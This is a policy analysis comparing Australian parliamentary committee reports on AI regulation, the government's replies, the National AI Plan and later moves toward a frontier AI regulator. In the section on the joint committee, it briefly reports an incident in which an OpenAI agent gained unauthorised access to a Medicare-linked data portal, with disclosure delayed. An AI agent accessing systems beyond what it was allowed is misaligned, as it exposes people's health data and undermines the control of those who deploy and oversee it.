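The last recommendation was for agencies' guidance to define every kind of AI system and application, with separate guidance for each. This would help an official who needs to know whether a rule about chatbots also covers a risk model. But many systems combine several kinds. The automated gates at Australian airports use AI to match a traveller's face to a document, apply fixed rules to decide whether to open, and refer anyone they reject to a person. Separate guidance could leave nobody responsible for checking the whole process.

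### The three committees side by side

The table covers both of the education committee's reports.

| Subject | Senate committee | Education committee | Audit committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law | **Introduce** a dedicated law on high-risk AI for the whole economy | **Regulate** education technology companies and AI developers; **adopt** the mandatory guardrails and treat AI used for employment purposes as high-risk | **Consider** standalone legislation and mandatory rules for the public sector |
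| Automated decisions | **Implement** a right to meaningful information, a legal framework for government services and a monitoring body | **Legislate** a right to an explanation at work; **ban** final decisions made without any human oversight | **Consider** rules with clear thresholds for AI's part in decisions |
| Effects on workers | **Extend** safety law to AI risks; **consult** on further rules | **Keep** employers liable for AI decisions; **strengthen** duties to consult staff; **develop** a safety code | **Consider** compulsory training and a ban on AI surveillance of public sector staff |
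| Data and privacy | **Implement** the privacy review's proposals on automated decisions; **require** disclosure of and payment for copyrighted training data | **Work with** developers and schools to keep students' data in Australia and stop its sale; **ban** the sale of workers' personal data | **Consider** updating the Archives Act |
| Domestic capability | **Continue to increase** support | **Build** education tools on Australian material; **establish** a fund for Australian-owned technology | No programme, though new frameworks must deal with "sovereign risks" |
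| Continuing oversight | **Establish** a body to monitor automated decisions in government services | **Require** regular bias audits; **give** the Fair Work Commission, the workplace tribunal, a role in privacy disputes | **Establish** a permanent joint committee with approval powers |

The committees agreed that voluntary guidance was not enough, but they differed on how soon to replace it. The Senate committee told the government to introduce a law, and about three months later the audit committee asked officials to consider one. Burney called legislation "essential" in her foreword, so the audit committee's recommendation is weaker than her own view. The cautious wording suited the evidence, which was mostly about agencies rather than the companies that an economy-wide law would bind. However, the government could carry out the recommendation in full without ever introducing a bill.

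The committees also differed on surveillance. The education committee's report, the Parliament of Australia's *The Future of Work* (2025), asked for consultation with workers and better protection against "excessive and unreasonable" monitoring. It sought a ban only on technological surveillance related to a protected attribute, such as race or disability. The audit committee's ban would give public servants much more protection than other workers, if the working group took it up.

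The education committee was stricter than the audit committee about where data should be stored, and wanted no student data held offshore. CSIRO and the Australian Academy of Science told the audit committee that sensitive government data should stay in Australia when necessary, though the Academy wanted this requirement "tightly defined and minimised". Report 510 has no recommendation on where agencies should store tax or welfare records.

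### Following an automated decision through the reports

All three committees had little information about how widely the government automates decisions. The Attorney-General's Department was designing the legal framework for such decisions, but it told senators that it had not comprehensively audited their use across federal agencies (Parliament of Australia, *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report).

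Witnesses to the Senate committee disagreed about bias in AI. Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher at the University of Adelaide, argued that machines are easier to correct than people because "you can ask a machine how biased it is". A national research centre on automated decisions replied that trying to control bias in a system's output had not yet proved effective. Both claims can be true, since a test can reveal a bias that developers do not know how to remove.

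There was more agreement that people should stay involved. Peter Leonard of the Law Council told senators that the people overseeing a system must understand its limits. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told the audit committee much the same, and added that agencies should not use a tool that leaves the decision-maker unable to give reasons. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, warned that a system trained on a mistaken reading of the law could produce a very large number of wrong decisions, all of which the agency would have to reverse.

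The recommendations differ in how they would affect a job applicant whom a federal department rejects using AI. A fifth of respondents to the union's survey said they had been through a public service recruitment process that used AI, and more than half of those reported problems with it. Under the Senate committee's proposals, the rejected applicant could ask for meaningful information about how the system reached its decision, if the decision was substantially automated and the rejection counted as a "legal or similarly significant" effect. The proposed framework for government services would probably not help, because a job application is not a service.

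The education committee would give this applicant more protection. The department would have to disclose that it used AI, and the applicant would have a right, based on European law, to an explanation. Software could not make the final decision "without any human oversight". Because of the word "any", an official who approved a list of rejections without reading the applications might satisfy this rule. Finlay's standard of an "informed human in the loop" would be harder to meet. Under Report 510, the applicant's protection would depend on whether the working group proposed a threshold, what the threshold was and whether the government adopted it.

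The Senate committee's proposals would cover a repeat of the Robodebt welfare scheme, because they apply to automated decisions with or without AI. The education committee's would not, because they concern workplaces. Several witnesses cited Robodebt to the audit committee, but its proposed thresholds are for "AI involvement" in decisions and, on a plain reading, would not cover a scheme that relied on simple arithmetic. The audit committee also warned against using AI for decisions on welfare, criminal justice or immigration, iTnews reported, but its recommendations mention none of the three. Of those recommendations, only the one for a staff census mentions automated decision-making by name.

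## What the government did in reply, and why Parliament opened another inquiry

The government settled its AI policy before it answered any of the committees. On 2 December 2025 it released the National AI Plan, choosing to rely on existing laws rather than the dedicated AI law that the Senate committee wanted. It then replied to three of the reports in March and April 2026, mostly by referring to the plan.

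### The National AI Plan

The plan has three goals: to attract investment in AI and data centres, to spread the benefits to workers and smaller businesses, and to keep Australians safe. For safety, the government relies first on existing laws on privacy, consumer protection, workplaces, discrimination and online harm. Each regulator stays responsible for AI in its own field, and the government amends the law or adds a narrow new one when a particular harm appears. It had already done this in August 2024, when it clarified that the offence of sharing sexual images without consent covers images made with AI.

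*Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the Australian Government's plan, gives speed and certainty as the main reasons for targeted changes. Such changes would let ministers respond quickly as risks emerge, keep the rules in proportion to the harm, and give businesses stable laws. The government later added that workplace laws already apply to AI because they set out principles and do not depend on any particular technology. A Treasury review in October 2025 supported this view for consumers, finding that people who buy AI products have the same strong protections as people who buy anything else.

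This is a good answer to the worry that AI is entirely outside the law, but a weaker answer to the Senate committee's worry that people can't use their rights without knowing how a system reached its decision. The government called the existing frameworks "robust" in its replies but did not explain what had changed since the guardrails paper found them unfit for AI's distinct risks. It ended up closer to the Coalition senators, who wanted an AI Act only as a last resort, than to the Labor senator who chaired the committee.

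### The replies of 2026

| Report | Reply due | Reply | Form of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, final report | February 2025 | 1 April 2026 | By theme, with few separate verdicts |
| *Study Buddy or Influencer* | March 2025 | April 2026 | One recommendation supported, 24 noted |
| *The Future of Work* | August 2025 | March 2026 | By theme, with no separate verdicts |
| Report 510 | September 2025 at the latest | None listed in December 2025 | |

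The first two replies were about 13 months late, and the one on workplaces was about seven months late. The federal election of May 2025 explains some of the delay. The government probably also delayed its replies until the plan was ready, since all three came within about four months of the plan and repeat its goals.

In December 2025, nine months after the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit released Report 510, the committee's inquiry page listed no government reply. It is unclear whether the government has replied since.

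In its reply to the Senate committee, the Australian Government grouped the 13 recommendations by theme, together with those from the interim report, the Greens and Pocock. Under each theme it listed the recommendation numbers and then described its policies, so a reader has to work out which recommendations it accepted. Recommendations 1 to 3, on a dedicated law and the definition of high-risk AI, come under a heading on safety and regulation. The government in effect refused them there by saying that established laws would "remain the foundation".

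Other answers were more concrete. On work health and safety, the government pointed to a review of the national model laws that was considering AI and was due to finish in mid-2026. It was also drafting voluntary principles for data centres with the states, while the Greens had wanted benchmarks for energy and water.

The Senate committee had asked for voluntary codes on AI-generated content before the 2025 election, but the government did not reply until almost a year after it, too late for the answer to be of much use. By then an official taskforce had concluded that AI did not interfere with the running of the election and probably did not affect trust in the results. The government deferred any change to electoral law until another parliamentary committee finished reviewing the election.

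The reply on schools and universities was clearer because the Australian Government (2026) stated its position on each recommendation. It supported the one on school funding and "noted" the other 24, which means it acknowledged them without promising to carry them out. Its support required no new money because it had already agreed with every state and territory to put public schools on a path to full funding, with an estimated $16.5 billion of extra federal money over ten years. The dispute over that money began before the inquiry, so the committee can take little credit for the funding.

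The government was acting in some areas where it had only "noted" the committee's recommendations. The committee had asked it to consider making generative AI a national priority in education, and the government noted this but said that it was one. It was also putting $5 million into school pilots, including $2.3 million for a trial in Western Australia and $1.5 million to give all staff in New South Wales government schools access to a chatbot. Education ministers had paid a national agency $1.8 million to develop standards for AI products in schools, covering privacy, human rights and educational value. The committee had wanted the law to require independent checks of such products. The government offered only existing grant programs in response to the committee's proposals for a research fund and a national centre.

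The Australian Government (2026) responded to *The Future of Work* by arguing that current law already did much of what the education committee wanted. Employers remain accountable for decisions they make with AI. If a worker claims that an employer acted against them because of a protected attribute, the employer has to prove otherwise, whether or not it used AI. The government said surveillance was mainly for the states and territories to regulate. It promised to analyse the gaps in workplace law but did not take up the committee's request to treat AI used for employment purposes as high-risk.

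The government's confidence about jobs had a weak basis. It told the Senate committee that only 4 per cent of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation, and that the largest effects on employment were at least a decade away. Both claims came from Jobs and Skills Australia, a government research body, which had analysed the abilities of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in March 2023. Much more capable models were available by the time the government replied. The study may be a fair account of what GPT-4 could do to Australian jobs, but it is not a sound basis for a forecast of the next ten years. The government conceded that the effects were uncertain, and its employment department was monitoring occupations with different levels of exposure.

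### Where policy moved the committees' way

In four areas the government did something close to what committee members had sought. Each time there is at least one other good explanation.

Ministers announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with funding of $29.8 million over four years and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The institute tests the most advanced models, shares what it learns with ministers and regulators, and works with similar bodies abroad. The Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* gives its purpose as evaluating new AI capabilities and supporting timely action on risks.

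Pocock had asked for a body like the AI Safety Institute in 2024, but the Senate committee had not. Australia's international commitments explain the institute at least as well as the inquiry does. Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, four months before the Senate committee existed, and was a founding member of the international network that the institute now works with. Unions also wanted the institute. In techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*, a union representative welcomed a promise that it would be able to hold developers accountable to Australian law. But the government told the Senate committee that the institute would not be a regulator, so it can find a fault in a model but cannot order the developer to fix it.

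The planned legal framework for government services will cover automated decisions, whether or not they use AI. The Senate committee was asking the government to keep a promise it had made after the Robodebt royal commission. The committee doesn't seem to have sped up the work much, because in July 2026 Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities* still listed the framework as something for Attorney-General Michelle Rowland to develop.

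From 10 December 2026, a related privacy duty will require organisations under the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions they substantially automate and what personal information they use, if those decisions affect people's rights or interests. The duty comes from a 2024 Act that followed a review of privacy law finished in 2022. It is weaker than what the Senate committee wanted, because a rejected applicant could learn from the policy that a company automates such decisions, but not how it reached the decision about them. The government was still considering a right to request that information.

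The government ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would have let developers copy protected works to train AI without permission. This pleased the creators whose evidence had persuaded the Senate committee. However, the Productivity Commission had raised the idea of an exception in 2025, and creators had campaigned directly against it. The government's cultural policy had already promised a strong copyright framework.

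By refusing an exception, the government left the law unchanged. The Senate committee had wanted disclosure and payment, but the government had so far only consulted creators and technology companies on licensing, the status of material made with AI, and a cheaper way to pursue small claims.

**AI in the public service.** A November 2025 plan and a revised policy the next month made basic AI training compulsory for all staff in the agencies the policy covers. The government also planned a committee to review higher-risk uses, a chief AI officer in each agency, and clearer rules to keep contractors responsible for work they do with AI. The audit committee had asked officials to consider compulsory training nine months earlier, so its report may well have helped. But the government had issued its first AI policy for agencies before that inquiry opened, and it had a separate reason to train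 staff because it was expanding its own AI tools. Ministers can change these administrative rules without asking Parliament, whereas the audit committee wanted a parliamentary committee to approve them.

### The change of course in July 2026

On 15 July 2026, three and a half months after replying to the Senate committee, the government set up an office in the prime minister's department to "design and legislate" an Australian AI standard, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. The standard would include mandatory energy and water requirements for large AI data centres, for which the government had offered only voluntary principles in April.

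Copyright policy also shifted. The Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) interpreted the prime minister as signalling possible law reform.

These plans were closer to the Senate committee's recommendations than anything in the April reply, but the government had commercial reasons for them. Labor said the standards would speed up approvals for data centres, and the new office's job was to make it possible to train AI models in Australia. A company that wants to build there needs to know the rules on copyright, power and water before it spends money.

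The following week, ministers listed their priorities for AI safety, including a duty of care for online services, a second round of privacy reform, workplace safety, risks to consumers and the framework for automated decisions. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the "renewed energy" but questioned whether the list formed a coherent plan (Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*). The AI Safety Institute, which the government had promised for early 2026, had only recently appointed a general manager.

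### A new committee, on the opposition's proposal

The opposition proposed the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, and the government backed it. The Coalition wanted the committee to examine national security, productivity, living standards, control over data and whether existing laws were adequate, according to the Liberal Party of Australia's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. The Senate committee had examined some of these issues, but it no longer existed, and Parliament had no permanent committee to take over. The government was also about to write new standards, which gave both sides a reason to want a say in them.

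Jo Briskey of Labor chaired the committee alongside the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the company didn't disclose the breach until September. Parliament had already created the committee by then, so the breach can't have been the reason, but it did shape the committee's work.

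The committee sent early advice to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in a letter on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Companies wanting to train models in Australia would have to give security agencies early access to the models. The committee also wanted an immediate review of how the government protects its data, changes to copyright settings, and a continuing parliamentary inquiry that could quickly review new AI rules. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had already told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the one in June.

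Pocock accused the prime minister's office of vetting the letter before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP saw a marked-up copy in which a senior adviser had suggested changes and written "fine" beside some passages, according to its report in The Queenslander, *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently, and Briskey said its members had reached consensus on the letter. The copy is good evidence that the office read and commented on a draft, but it does not establish that any recommendation changed as a result. Even so, a committee's independence is harder to defend if it shows its advice to the prime minister's office before giving it to the prime minister.

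Others thought the committee was too gentle with AI companies. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wrote in *The Guardian* that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that when Walsh appeared on 21 October, Duniam demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions himself. That was a weak defence, since preparing questions is the committee's job. Firm questions can produce useful evidence. In 2024, senators got Google to concede that it trained on copyrighted work without permission.

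Darcie Newland of the Working with Women Alliance argued in The Point, a website run by the Australia Institute think tank, that members had given companies "free rein to advertise" and had not asked about harms AI was already causing. These harms included fake sexual images used to humiliate or coerce women, synthetic child abuse material, and discrimination in jobs and housing.

### A regulator, and then the final report

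On 10 November, before the committee had finished, Prime Minister Albanese announced a law that would set mandatory safety and security standards for "frontier" AI companies, which develop the most advanced models, and create a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government. They would also have to assess risks and publish information about their safety frameworks. The regulator could impose significant penalties. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that day that the government had set no date for introducing the bill.

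This goes well beyond the April reply, in which the government's only new AI body was an institute without enforcement powers. But it is much narrower than the law the Senate committee wanted. A bank that uses AI to assess loans, or an employer that uses it to reject job applicants, would have no new duties unless it also developed frontier models.

The October letter may have influenced the announcement, since the committee had asked for independent safety checks four weeks earlier, but the OpenAI breach is the more likely cause. In September the government ordered a rapid review of the breach, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to consider requiring AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the measures as the government's response to the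 breach. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports them in the context of wider unease about hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic.

The joint committee delivered its final report later that month, with more than 40 recommendations. It backed the regulator that Albanese had already announced and called for a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The role described in the October letter, monitoring AI and reviewing new regulation, was more modest than the approval powers the audit committee had wanted.

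The joint committee agreed with the Senate committee that developers should pay for the copyrighted work they train on. It also proposed a mechanism to make payment easier to enforce, and penalties for companies that do not comply. Staff had told the joint committee that managers often impose AI on them, but it recommended only that the government encourage earlier and more genuine consultation. The education committee had wanted stronger legal duties to consult in 2025. The joint committee also asked for help for small and medium-sized businesses, which wanted to use AI more but lacked the money and capacity.

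The joint committee was most specific about infrastructure. The Senate committee had asked only for a coordinated approach to data centres. The joint committee supported building more data centres and developing the ability to train frontier models in Australia, but wanted national standards for the data centres' effects on energy and water. It also recommended reserving some computing capacity for domestic use and setting conditions for companies that train advanced models in Australia, as Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports.

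In late November the government had the recommendations to consider. Under the Senate's three-month rule, its formal reply would be due in February 2027.
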